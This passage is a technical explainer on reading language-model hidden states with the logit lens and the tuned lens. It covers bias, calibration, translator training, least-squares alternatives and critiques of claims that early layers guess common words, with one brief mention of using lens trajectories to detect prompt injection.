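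The repeated input token is a bad prediction of the next word, but it correctly describes something in the hidden state. The lens gives next-token guesses in the middle layers of GPT-2 and the current token in the middle layers of BLOOM, and the list doesn't show which kind of information it contains. Belrose and colleagues point out that this varies between models and between layers of the same model, so the same word at the same depth can mean different things in different models.

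### Systematic bias

Some errors average out over many texts. An error that favours the same tokens on every text does not, and Belrose and colleagues devised a measure for it. Let q_l(v) be the probability that the lens at layer l gives to token v, averaged over every position in a large collection of text, and let p(v) be the same average for the model's final output. The lens is unbiased at layer l if the two averages agree for every token:

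q_l(v) = p(v) for all v

The size of the systematic bias is the KL divergence between the averages:

bias(l) = Σ_v p(v) log₂( p(v) / q_l(v) )

The two-token model with a missing offset is a small example of bias in the logit lens. If its two early states, (3, 1) and (5, −1), are equally common, the final output gives "cat" an average probability of 50%. The logit lens gives it 88% for one state and 99.8% for the other, an average of 94%. The bias is about 1.1 bits.

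In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the average probability the lens gives a token is typically about a sixteenth of the average the model gives it, with tokens weighted by the model's average. The final output of Pythia 160M has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times as large. The smaller model makes much worse predictions on individual texts, but it has learned how common each token is.

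This measure also sets a lower limit on the lens's average error on individual texts. The KL divergence between averaged distributions cannot exceed the average divergence between the individual ones, so a bias of 4 bits means that the lens diverges from the model's output by at least 4 bits on average. A low bias does not guarantee a low error, because a readout that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average token frequencies would have no bias.

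### Reading the layers as a changing belief

nostalgebraist describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. Belrose and colleagues argue that the bias rules this out. A rational agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, because if it expects to be more confident of rain tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. If the lens reliably gives some tokens too little probability at layer 10, someone who knew this could bet on those tokens at the odds the lens offers. Their expected winnings would grow without limit as the bets accumulated.

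The argument needs fairly weak assumptions. Suppose that the readout at each layer is a calibrated belief, meaning that it equals the true probability of each next token given whatever information the layer has:

q_l(v) = P(v | information at layer l)

Averaged over all texts, the right-hand side is the overall frequency of v, no matter how much information the layer contains. A calibrated belief would therefore have the same average at every layer, even if some layers erase information that earlier ones contained. This holds even though the prompt is fixed and the later layers partly just compute on it, because an agent that is still thinking can also learn how common each word is. A bias of 4 to 5 bits is far too large for the readout to be a calibrated belief.

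However, the bias may come from the readout rather than the hidden state, as in the two-token example, where an offset removes it. So the argument counts against treating the lens's probabilities as the model's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model lacks an estimate of the next token that improves from layer to layer. The lens can still be useful for comparing texts at the same layer, because a constant preference for some tokens affects both texts. Comparisons between layers are riskier because, if the bias changes with depth, a word can rise in the ranking from layer 10 to layer 20 whatever the text is about.

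Removing the bias would still not make the readout a belief, because its confidence can change predictably even when the average frequency of each token is right. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the lens to multiple-choice humanities questions and compared its confidence with its accuracy. In Microsoft's Phi-2, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened until layer 28 and then narrowed, with little change in accuracy. Someone who knew this pattern could predict at layer 28 that confidence would fall.

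Curth and colleagues found something similar when they asked models how two characters in a short story about a family were related. In almost all the models, the readout became more certain through the later layers and then less certain in the last few. A calibrated agent that only gains information becomes more certain on average, so its beliefs would not follow this pattern. But models trained on general text need not be calibrated on artificial family stories.

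Joshi and colleagues interpret the pattern in Phi-2 as a phase in which the model corrects its overconfidence. But no later layer uses the probabilities that the lens computes at layer 28. The excess confidence might appear only because the lens applies the final normalisation too early, and it might have no effect on the model's processing. Entropy neurons in the last layer could explain some of the late fall in confidence, but not the fall in earlier layers. Showing that the model itself represents too much confidence at layer 28 would require evidence that does not depend on the lens.

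### Late layers and a narrower question

The lens is most dependable in late layers, where it skips few updates and the states are closer to the coordinates that W_U was trained to decode. Curth and colleagues checked this before using the lens, on stories that ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the answer had to be one of 14 family words. They added up the probability that the lens gave to all 14 words at each layer. In every GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama model they tried, the total became very high at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Before that layer, the top tokens would have had little to do with the task.

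*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, similarly restricts the lens to the last ten layers, where pieces of romanised words are visible, because readouts from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. It treats a word in the readout as a sign that the word is decodable from the state, without assuming that the model uses it.

Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens over a trained alternative because they wanted to know how close each state was to one from which the model could read off the answer directly. The lens suits that question because it leaves out the later layers. Its result can still differ greatly from the model's output. On the hardest stories, with ten family relations to combine, the lens reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's final accuracy was 10%. The model's final prediction was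 often a blank line instead of an answer, perhaps because its later training had used a different question format.

### Why middle layers resemble the output at all

Besides the skip connection, nostalgebraist gave weight decay as a reason why the lens works in GPT-2. Weight decay is a common training penalty on the squared weights, and it favours many small changes over one large one. A change of size 4 in one layer adds 16 to the penalty, but four changes of size 1 in separate layers add only 4. This helps explain why neighbouring layers have similar coordinates, but not why a concept that the model isn't about to output would lie near the W_U direction for its name.

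Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposes an answer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write about *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. His example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves much of its stored information about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before later words show which fact is needed. Many other names might also produce "basketball", and many later computations might use it, so it is efficient for all of them to write and read the concept along a shared direction.

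These computations can use any direction for the concept, as long as they all use the same one, which Nanda compares to a coordination problem. Each training text involves only a few of them and shifts the shared direction somewhat arbitrarily. But when the next word is "basketball", the model does best if the concept already lies partly along the W_U direction for that word. Over many texts, the shifts towards the W_U direction add up, while the others tend to cancel. The concept therefore stays partly aligned with its word, even when the word isn't about to appear.

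Partial alignment between a concept's direction in the hidden state and its word's row in W_U may be enough for the lens to reveal the concept. In a stream of 1,600 dimensions, the best accidental match among 50,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.1. If the rows of W_U were random and equally long, a state containing only "basketball" would therefore rank that word first at a cosine of 0.15, an angle of 81 degrees. If the concept made up half the length of the state, the cosine between its direction and the word's row would have to be above about 0.2. These figures underestimate the alignment needed in practice, because real rows are not random and related words can also score highly. But a word can sometimes appear in the lens's output even if, as Oskin argues, models benefit from keeping intermediate content away from the output directions.

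Nanda presents the account as his best guess, and no one has tested it directly. It implies that the logit lens should fail for some concepts. A concept that only one later computation reads is less likely to lie along the shared direction. A concept with no token of its own, such as the number twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits, has no single W_U row to align with. The lens may also miss a concept whose word is unlikely to come next. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan", though it may well come later, which is one reason Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to find such concepts more reliably. One could test the account by checking whether, during training, concepts that often appear as the next word align with their W_U rows earlier or more closely than equally common concepts that rarely do.

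## The tuned lens: a trained translator for each layer

The logit lens treats everything the later layers add as zero. Belrose and colleagues replaced that zero with a term learned in a short training run. Their method, the tuned lens, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains one translator per layer to map hidden states into the coordinates W_U takes as input.

### An offset and then a matrix

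They built the translator in two steps. The first adds a learned vector b_l, the offset, to every hidden state of layer l:

logits = W_U norm(h_l + b_l)

The offset stands in for the average of the later updates, like the (0, 4) that corrected the two-token model's readout. It could also cancel a large constant component, like the one that the token vectors of the smallest GPT-Neo share.

By adding a constant offset before the final normalisation, the tuned lens can also preserve some information about the strength of the evidence that normalisation would otherwise remove. In the version of the two-token model with a third coordinate that has zero weight for both words, the states (4, 0, 0) and (0.04, 0, 0) both give "cat" 85% after normalisation, though the first contains a hundred times as much evidence. With an offset of (0, 0, 4), the first gives "cat" 77% and the second 50%, because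 the offset makes up nearly all of the weaker state.

Adding an offset cannot undo a rotation. Again ignoring normalisation, suppose a layer's representation is rotated by 90 degrees, so that dog is stored as (4, 0) and cat as (0, −4). In both states the logit for "cat" is 4 higher than the logit for "dog", so the fixed readout gives "cat" 98% each time. Any offset changes that difference by the same amount in both states, so the readout still gives them the same probabilities. The matrix [0, −1; 1, 0] separates them by turning the dog state into (0, 4) and the cat state into (4, 0).

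The second step therefore multiplies the state by a learned matrix A_l before adding the offset:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l) = W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The translator for layer l multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A_l and adds a constant vector b_l, which makes it an affine map. *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the method's software, explains that hidden states may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, and that an affine map can correct all three. If A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

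Each translator applies the same map to every text and position, and its input is the hidden state at a single position. If attention in a late layer copies a word from earlier in the text, as may have happened with "plasma" in nostalgebraist's test, translators for earlier layers can't read that copy because their input doesn't contain it yet.

### Why the target is the model's own output

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the readout's distribution q_l as close as possible to the model's final distribution p, on average over many texts:

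minimise E[ KL(p ‖ q_l) ]

This loss does not use the word that actually comes next in the text. Suppose a model wrongly completes the planet prompt with "blue", while the training texts have "red". A probe trained on the texts could learn to return "red" from the words "fourth planet", and someone might conclude that the model knew the colour. The translator is trained to match the model's output, so predicting "blue" lowers its loss. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not push the translator to learn facts that the model has not learned.

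The training target does not prevent a translator from learning to do computation that the model itself does in later layers. This may be why the tuned lens gave "red" so early for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The loss also determines what the readout should return when it is uncertain. Suppose two texts produce states that the translator cannot tell apart. The model ends up giving "red" 80% and "blue" 20% on one, and the reverse on the other. The lowest average KL divergence comes from the average of the two distributions, 50% each. In general, the ideal readout at layer l is

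q_l(v) = E[ p(v) | h_l ]

Averaging this over all texts gives the model's own average probability for v, so an ideal readout has no systematic bias. A real translator can't match the ideal because it is limited to one affine map and the existing W_U, but training moves it closer. At a layer that contains little information about the output, the ideal readout is close to the model's average output, so "the" or a comma at the top of the list may only mean that the translator could extract nothing more specific.

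The tuned lens's prediction is at most the best obtainable from the hidden state with an affine map followed by W_U. A more flexible probe might predict the model's output better, although FAR and EleutherAI describe the tuned lens's prediction as the best that can be made from the hidden state.

### Training

The translators start at the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026), a paper on interpreting image inputs, describes each translator as a correction added to the state, which makes its matrix A_l = I + D_l. A penalty on the size of D_l keeps the translator near the identity unless a change improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

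Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for 250 steps using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, lowering the learning rate linearly. Each step used 262,144 (2^18) tokens in chunks of 2,048, for a total of about 66 million tokens. Where possible, they took the text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. They evaluated the translators on a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens.

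Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. The training seems to be reproducible. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a new tuned lens for Pythia with a different optimiser and 100 million tokens of web text. The new lens's layer-by-layer scores had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those of the published lens.

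### Predictions from earlier layers

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss in nats:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_t log q(x_t) )

A perplexity of 20 means the readout is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is computed from the actual next token x_t, so it measures something the translators were not directly trained to improve.

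In 2023 tests, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model tested. Its results also varied less between independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its systematic bias was far below the logit lens's 4 to 5 bits. It also gave interpretable predictions before layer 21 of that model, where even nostalgebraist's repair, which keeps the model's last layer, had failed. The repair can be combined with a translator. On BLOOM 560M, the translators lowered perplexity with or without the last layer, so they corrected something that the last layer alone did not.

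The logit lens already works fairly well on GPT-2, so GPT-2 is a harder test of whether translators are worth training. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran both lenses on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, using 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which each lens ranked the actual next token first.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
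| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The affine translator triples the accuracy at layer 0, but only to 9%, which is still far below the final 39%. Accuracy also rises steeply between layers 6 and 9 under both lenses, so that rise is not just a result of the logit lens using the wrong coordinates. The two lenses agree at layer 11 because the hidden states there are already in the coordinates the readout expects.

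Balogh also recorded the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked the right token at the top. This happened at some layer for 47% of tokens, 8 percentage points more than the final output got right. The lens makes a prediction at every layer, so it has more chances to be right than the single final output. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model had identified those tokens and then discarded them.

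In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues repeated a design by Halawi and colleagues, giving models prompts that contained worked examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens was most accurate at an early layer, and accuracy fell to chance by the final layer. So a translator trained to copy the model's output can give better answers from a single early layer than the output itself. The translator had learned what output usually follows from a given kind of state on ordinary text, and on these prompts the later layers departed from that pattern.

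### What the sequence of predictions is good for

Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of readouts from successive layers a prediction trajectory. When they ran Pythia 12B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gave very confident predictions at early layers once the model had processed "It was the best of times". The researchers took this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the passage.

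They also tested whether trajectories relate to how hard an example is. For each multiple-choice question, they found the layer after which the readout's top answer stopped changing, and the point in Pythia 12B's training after which the model's answer stopped changing. The readout tended to settle at later layers on questions the model learned later in training. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two was positive on all 11 tasks reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. It was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. This is useful evidence because the translators were trained only on the finished model, without information about when it learned each question.

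A test on prompt injection had a less clear result. In a prompt injection, text inserted into the input tells the model to ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues trained anomaly detectors on the trajectories of normal prompts, then added a message telling Pythia 12B to print a particular wrong answer. Detectors based on the tuned lens were nearly perfect on five of nine tasks and mostly better than those based on the logit lens. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual a middle layer's hidden state was, did about as well overall, so detecting the attack didn't require translating hidden states into words.

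### Fine-tuned models and model stitching

Developers often train a base model further to make a chat assistant, and the translators might then need retraining too. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA 13B. They used LLaMA's translators unchanged, together with Vicuna's own unembedding.

On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the copied translators' KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of translators trained on Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations, there was no significant difference. This suggests that fine-tuning left the coordinates that matter for the next token mostly unchanged in this pair of models. The same may not be true of heavier training, such as later, longer reinforcement learning runs. Fine-tuning could also have changed a few directions that matter only on rare prompts, with little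 effect on the divergence measured on ordinary text.

The method is closely related to model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015 for image models. They joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another and trained only an affine map at the join. If the combined network works well, the upper layers can use the lower layers' output once the map has converted its coordinates. The tuned lens does this within a single model, joining layer l directly to the final normalisation and W_U.

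In ordinary stitching, many layers remain above the join and can continue the computation. The tuned lens leaves almost nothing above the join, so the translator must do almost all the remaining computation itself. Good predictions from an early layer show that an affine map can turn that layer's states into roughly the right output, but not that the layer holds the same content as the final one.

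### Linear maps fitted by least squares

At the same time as Belrose and colleagues, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method with a different objective. They collected pairs of hidden states from the same position at two layers, l and m, and found the matrix that best predicts the later state from the earlier one:

minimise Σ ‖A h_l − h_m‖²

These maps come from linear regression, which needs much less computation than training by gradient descent. The regression used 9,000 states per layer, each from a different Wikipedia sentence, while the tuned lens used about 66 million. The maps have no offset and can connect any two layers, not just an early layer and the last one.

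In the 48-layer GPT-2, the linear map's top token matched the model's own top token 28% to 45% of the time in early layers. Up to layer 44, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. On a smaller GPT-2, fitting the maps on news articles and testing them on Wikipedia lowered the match rate by 5.5% relative to the original score, and the reverse lowered it by 8%, so the maps mostly captured something general about the model.

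The gains were larger in BERT, which predicts masked words. In its first ten layers, the top token read from an unmodified state was almost never among BERT's own top choices for a masked position. With the linear maps, the match rate was 8% to 52%, depending on the layer and whether the researchers counted BERT's top 1, 5 or 10 choices. Kao and colleagues had found that BERT's output layer could recover the input from any layer, but a masked position has no input word to recover.

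Yom Din and colleagues partly wanted to save computation by stopping the forward pass as soon as an early readout is confident enough. At 95% agreement with the full 24-layer GPT-2, the linear maps saved 3.3 layers on average and the logit lens saved 1.4. A map that jumps straight to the answer is an advantage for this purpose, because the aim is to skip the steps in between.

### Why the two objectives give different words

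A translator trained with least squares predicts the average final state, while one trained with the KL loss predicts the average final distribution. These can differ when an early state can lead to different final states. Suppose the two-token model also has the word "animal", with a logit of 0.6 times the sum of the two coordinates, and an early state is equally likely to end up as (4, 0) or (0, 4). The model's top word is then either "cat" or "dog", but least squares predicts the average state, (2, 2), where the top word is "animal".

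| | "cat" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the final distributions (KL) | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Readout of the average final state, (2, 2) | 29% | 29% | 43% |

The map fitted by least squares ranks "animal" first because the average of a cat state and a dog state happens to give that word a high score. The model in this example has no abstract stage of processing in which it has identified an animal but not yet which one, though a reader could take the ranking as a sign of one.

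The KL loss does not reward preserving information that has no effect on the next-token prediction. William S makes this point in a forum comment, *William S's Shortform*, and suggests training a second lens to recover the input token from each layer. Least squares, by contrast, penalizes errors in every coordinate of the final state, including those that W_U barely uses, so it may keep more of the information the model holds for later positions, if that information survives to the last layer. But it penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether they change the top word or barely affect the output.

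Both 2023 papers left a direct comparison of the two methods to future work. Their published numbers don't show which method works better, because one paper mainly reported perplexity and the other how often the top tokens matched.

### Smaller and larger translators

The designs also differ greatly in size. The table shows how many learned parameters each would need per layer for a model with hidden states of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

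| Translator | Learned numbers per layer | What the usual fit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 4,096 | Matching the final distribution with one correction for all states |
| Narrow linear map | 335,872 | Reproducing the later state through a bottleneck of 41 dimensions |
| Full linear map | 16,777,216 | Reproducing every coordinate of the later state |
| Tuned lens | 16,781,312 | Matching the final distribution |
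| New unembedding | 204,800,000 | Matching the final distribution, or the true next token |

Replacing W_U with a new unembedding for each layer would require about 6.6 billion learned numbers in a 32-layer model, compared with 540 million for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings needed many more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse perplexity. Keeping W_U also makes the words easier to interpret, because every layer's readout uses the same directions for the same tokens. With a separate unembedding for each layer, "Mars" at layer 10 and "Mars" at layer 20 would be outputs of two unrelated classifiers.

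The narrow map comes from *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), which limits the map to 1% of the model's width by multiplying two thin matrices. This makes it sensitive to rogue dimensions, which are coordinates with huge values, because all coordinates of the later state share the same few dimensions of the map, and the coordinates with the largest variance can take up most of them. Ordinary least squares fits each coordinate with its own row of the matrix, so a coordinate with huge values does not affect how well the others are fitted.

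An even more restricted translator rescales each coordinate separately and cannot rotate anything. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained such translators by least squares and found that they made readouts slightly less readable on four of six models. This failure seems to be weak evidence against hidden, decodable content, and weaker than the failure of a translator that can rotate, because a translator that cannot rotate should be expected to miss content that lies along rotated directions. The paper argues that it is stronger evidence.

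### Other architectures and other inputs

Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV carry a fixed-size summary of the earlier text from one token to the next instead of using attention. They still have a residual stream, and in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on three Mamba models and one RWKV model with almost the same recipe. The tuned lenses had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and their perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

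In Mamba's earliest layers, though, even the tuned lens returned the input tokens. Like GPT-2, Mamba uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the identity map that training starts from already decodes the input. Apparently, either training did not move the translators far enough from that starting point, or the early states contained too little else that an affine map could use. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) instead computes the map for Mamba from derivatives of the later layers, rather than training it to match an output.

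The tuned lens has also worked less well on images. *LatentLens* applied it to four models that combine a language model with an image encoder, training it only at image positions. It was 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens on one model and worse on the other three. On one of them it helped in early layers, but interpretability fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A likely reason is that such models usually learn to predict text, so their output at an image position may have little to do with the image, and a translator trained to copy that output would gain nothing.

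Matching the output is also the wrong goal for some uses on text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answers by adding a direction to its hidden states at one layer, and used readouts to choose that layer. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens chose a layer three too early. It had found information about the answer there, but adding a direction at that layer had only 8% of the effect it had at the best layer.

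## When a translator reports the answer instead of the layer's content

The tuned lens often returns the right word several layers before the logit lens does, but this doesn't show that the model had the word by then. The translator could have made it appear early, through either its offset or its matrix. The offset is a constant learned from the model's outputs, and the matrix can carry out part of the computation that later layers would have done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless takes the translators to reveal that factual information "often emerges much earlier in the network" than the logit lens suggests.

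Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ordinary text, the tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. But they found the tuned lens the least useful of the three on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step.

### The best readout of an uninformative layer

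Suppose a layer's states hold nothing that the translator can use, so the readout has to return the same distribution q for every text. Training still minimises the average KL divergence from the model's outputs p. If p̄ is the average of those outputs over all texts, the loss splits into two parts:

E[KL(p ‖ q)] = E[KL(p ‖ p̄)] + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The best constant readout q is the model's average output p̄, which has common tokens at the top. This follows from writing log(p/q) as log(p/p̄) + log(p̄/q) and averaging over texts. The first part measures how much the model's outputs vary from text to text and does not depend on q. The second part is zero only when q = p̄.

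A list of top words exaggerates how common the listed tokens are. Suppose a model gives "the" 30% on every text and the other 70% to a word that differs from text to text, with 100 such words equally common. On average, "the" gets 30% and each other word 0.7%. The best constant readout matches these averages, so it ranks "the" first on every text, though the model never does. Someone reading these lists could easily conclude that the layer predicts "the" and that later layers correct it, even though the layer has contributed nothing.

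A translator can produce nearly the same output for every hidden state even if its matrix stays at the identity. If the offset is ten times as long as the hidden state, the state makes up only about a tenth of the vector after normalisation, and the offset mostly decides the ranking. Similarly, Oskin (2026) notes in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that tying an attention head's output to the vocabulary during training makes the head collapse into a constant that reflects word frequencies.

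### The offset in Claude's early layers

Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this limiting case in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, layers 0 to 33 on their scale of 0 to 100. Leaving out the tuned lens's offset, the directions that the logit lens and the tuned lens use for each vocabulary token had an average cosine of about 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees. Yet the two lenses almost never gave the same top word, and their distributions were far apart. When the researchers removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero.

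In these layers, the matrix has almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output comes from a term that is the same for every text. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input" there.

That conclusion goes a little further than the measurements. The hidden state still passes through the identity matrix, and an offset can correct a readout that depends on the state. In the two-token model with a missing constant, adding (0, 4) was enough to give "dog" for one state and "cat" for the other. This is unlikely in Claude's early layers because the logit lens returns mostly noise there, so the part of the readout that varies between texts probably carries little information. Measuring how much the tuned lens's distribution changes between texts would test this directly.

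The matrix can also stay near the identity when the early states hold plenty of information. Training starts at the identity and penalises departures from it, so the matrix will barely change if no linear map of the state predicts the output much better than a constant does. This can happen when the information is in a form that only the later layers can turn into an output.

### "Red" without Mars

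In Claude's middle layers, the tuned lens does respond to the prompt, but it ranks the predicted output highest. On the planet prompt, it gives "red" from layer 38 onward, while "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers.

A translator's matrix can turn a layer's content into the answer because the training loss depends only on how well the result matches the model's output. The loss therefore rewards a step of reasoning as much as a change of coordinates, and the same matrix can do either. In the two-token model, the matrix [0, −1; 1, 0] corrected a layer that stored dog along the cat axis. If the first axis instead stands for "Mars" and the second for "red", that matrix performs a step of reasoning by turning Mars into red.

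One matrix has to serve every text, and it would be a poor rule to replace Mars with red everywhere. But a translator can combine several pieces of information by adding up their effects on each word's logit. Suppose the state contains Mars and also the information that a colour should come next, with nothing about red. A translator could have learned these contributions, again leaving out normalisation:

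| Word | Logit from Mars | Logit from "a colour comes next" | Total | Probability among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 87% |
| "blue" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12% |
| "Mars" | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2% |

The readout gives "red" a probability of 87% before any layer of the model has computed the colour. "Mars" gets a lower probability, even though the state contains it, because the translator has learned that planets are rarely the next word where a colour is expected.

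Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the tuned lens infers from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. It behaved the same way on their other examples. Partway through a protein sequence, it gave the next letter, while the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of intermediate concepts. At the end of a line of poetry and in a face drawn with text characters, the tuned lens gave whitespace. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the lenses' weaknesses, but the tuned lens also recovered fewer known intermediate concepts on larger sets of prompts.

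The translator could have produced "red" at layer 38 in several ways, though. It may have combined Mars with the expected colour, as in the table, or used "fourth planet" directly. It may also have picked up only that a colour comes next, and "red" could be the most likely colour. The last explanation is plausible because the Jacobian lens showed "color" before "Mars" on this prompt. Changing "fourth" to "eighth" would help distinguish these explanations, because the eighth planet, Neptune, is blue. If the tuned lens still gave "red" at layer 38, it would not yet be using the planet. If it gave "blue", the state would contain enough to identify the answer, but it would still be unclear whether the model or the translator had connected the planet to its colour.

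Claude may also associate "fourth planet" directly with "red", and the colour may really be in the state by layer 38. The tuned lens's list would look the same. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens's training objective correlational in the sense that the translator learns which outputs tend to go with which states, whether or not the later layers use the same parts of the state to produce those outputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats this objection.

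The problem also occurs with a different kind of readout. The same researchers built a "template lens" for words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of those passages, subtracted the average for all the words and multiplied the result by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix. This gives the direction that best separates contexts where the word is about to appear from other contexts. Unlike the tuned lens, the template lens uses neither a KL loss nor W_U, but its readouts also sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers. The likely cause is that both methods learn to predict the upcoming word. However, the template lens recovered single-token intermediate concepts about as well as the Jacobian lens, so fitting a readout to upcoming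 words does not always hide the intermediate steps.

### Do early layers guess common words?

The limiting case matters for the argument in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) that models "guess then refine", meaning that early layers predict common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues released for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ran the models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

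In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top words at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia. These ten tokens make up about a quarter of the text and 33% of the model's final top predictions. Almost 80% of the common words that ranked first at the first layer no longer ranked first at the final layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Gupta and colleagues explain that at early layers the model has gathered little context and has not yet reached the middle MLPs, where they think most facts are stored. Its best strategy is therefore to predict words by their overall frequency. This is nearly the same reasoning as in the limiting case, where early states also contain little information about the next word. The difference is that Gupta and colleagues attribute the word frequencies to the early layers, which they say promote common words. The frequencies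 could instead come from the translator's offset, which training fits to the model's final outputs, and in that case the early layers need not promote anything.

The high rate of replacement fits either account. A readout that always returned "the" would also disagree with the final output on most texts.

### Four checks on the lens

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens itself might produce the common words, and they give four reasons to think it does not.

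They first compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the model's final output. The two matched at early layers, so they concluded that the lens does not give common tokens too much probability. A constant readout equal to p̄ would match perfectly, though. The check rules out a lens that inflates common tokens beyond their normal frequency, but the offset account does not require such inflation.

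They also ran the logit lens, which mostly returned rare tokens in early layers. They attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers and to rare tokens making up nearly all of the vocabulary. This is reasonable, but it means the preference for common words appears only after adding a trained translator, as the offset account also predicts.

Their third argument is that the training loss is the same at every layer, so a general fault in it should have affected all layers, but common words dominate only in the early ones. However, a translator that falls back on the average output would also do so mainly in early layers, because the average is the best readout only where the state contains little useful information.

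As a last check, the researchers trained new translators for Pythia 6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it would influence training about as much as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers, and they took this as evidence that the early states really contain it.

The meaning of this result depends on how the reduction worked. If it shrank the term for "the" in the KL divergence, the best readout would give "the" far less probability no matter what the state contained. A constant readout that had given it 5% would now give it about 0.005%. Even for a state that leads the model to give "the" 90%, the best readout would give it less than 1%. The fact that "the" still appears would then suggest that training had not reached the best solution for the new loss, perhaps because the rows of W_U for common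 words are similar, so raising one word's score raises the others.

If the reduction instead gave little weight to positions where "the" comes next, a constant readout would keep "the" near the top, because models often give "the" some probability where another word follows. Suppose a model gives it 5% on average, and 50% at the positions where it does come next. Leaving out those positions lowers its average only to about 2.6%, still enough to place it among the most common tokens. On either reading, the experiment does not distinguish information in the state from the translator's preference for frequent words, and it changed the weight of only one word.

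### Evidence that the lens uses some of the input

The strict version of the offset account, in which the early readout is a constant, does not fit these models well either. A constant readout would have one top word at layer 1, but the lens for Pythia 6.9B had many, and about 10% of them came from outside the thousand most common tokens. Random variation in the states could explain this variety, but it is harder to explain why a little over 20% of the common words that ranked first at layer 1 were also the model's final choice. A constant readout could match that rate only if a single token made up a fifth of the final top predictions, but the ten most common tokens together made up just a third.

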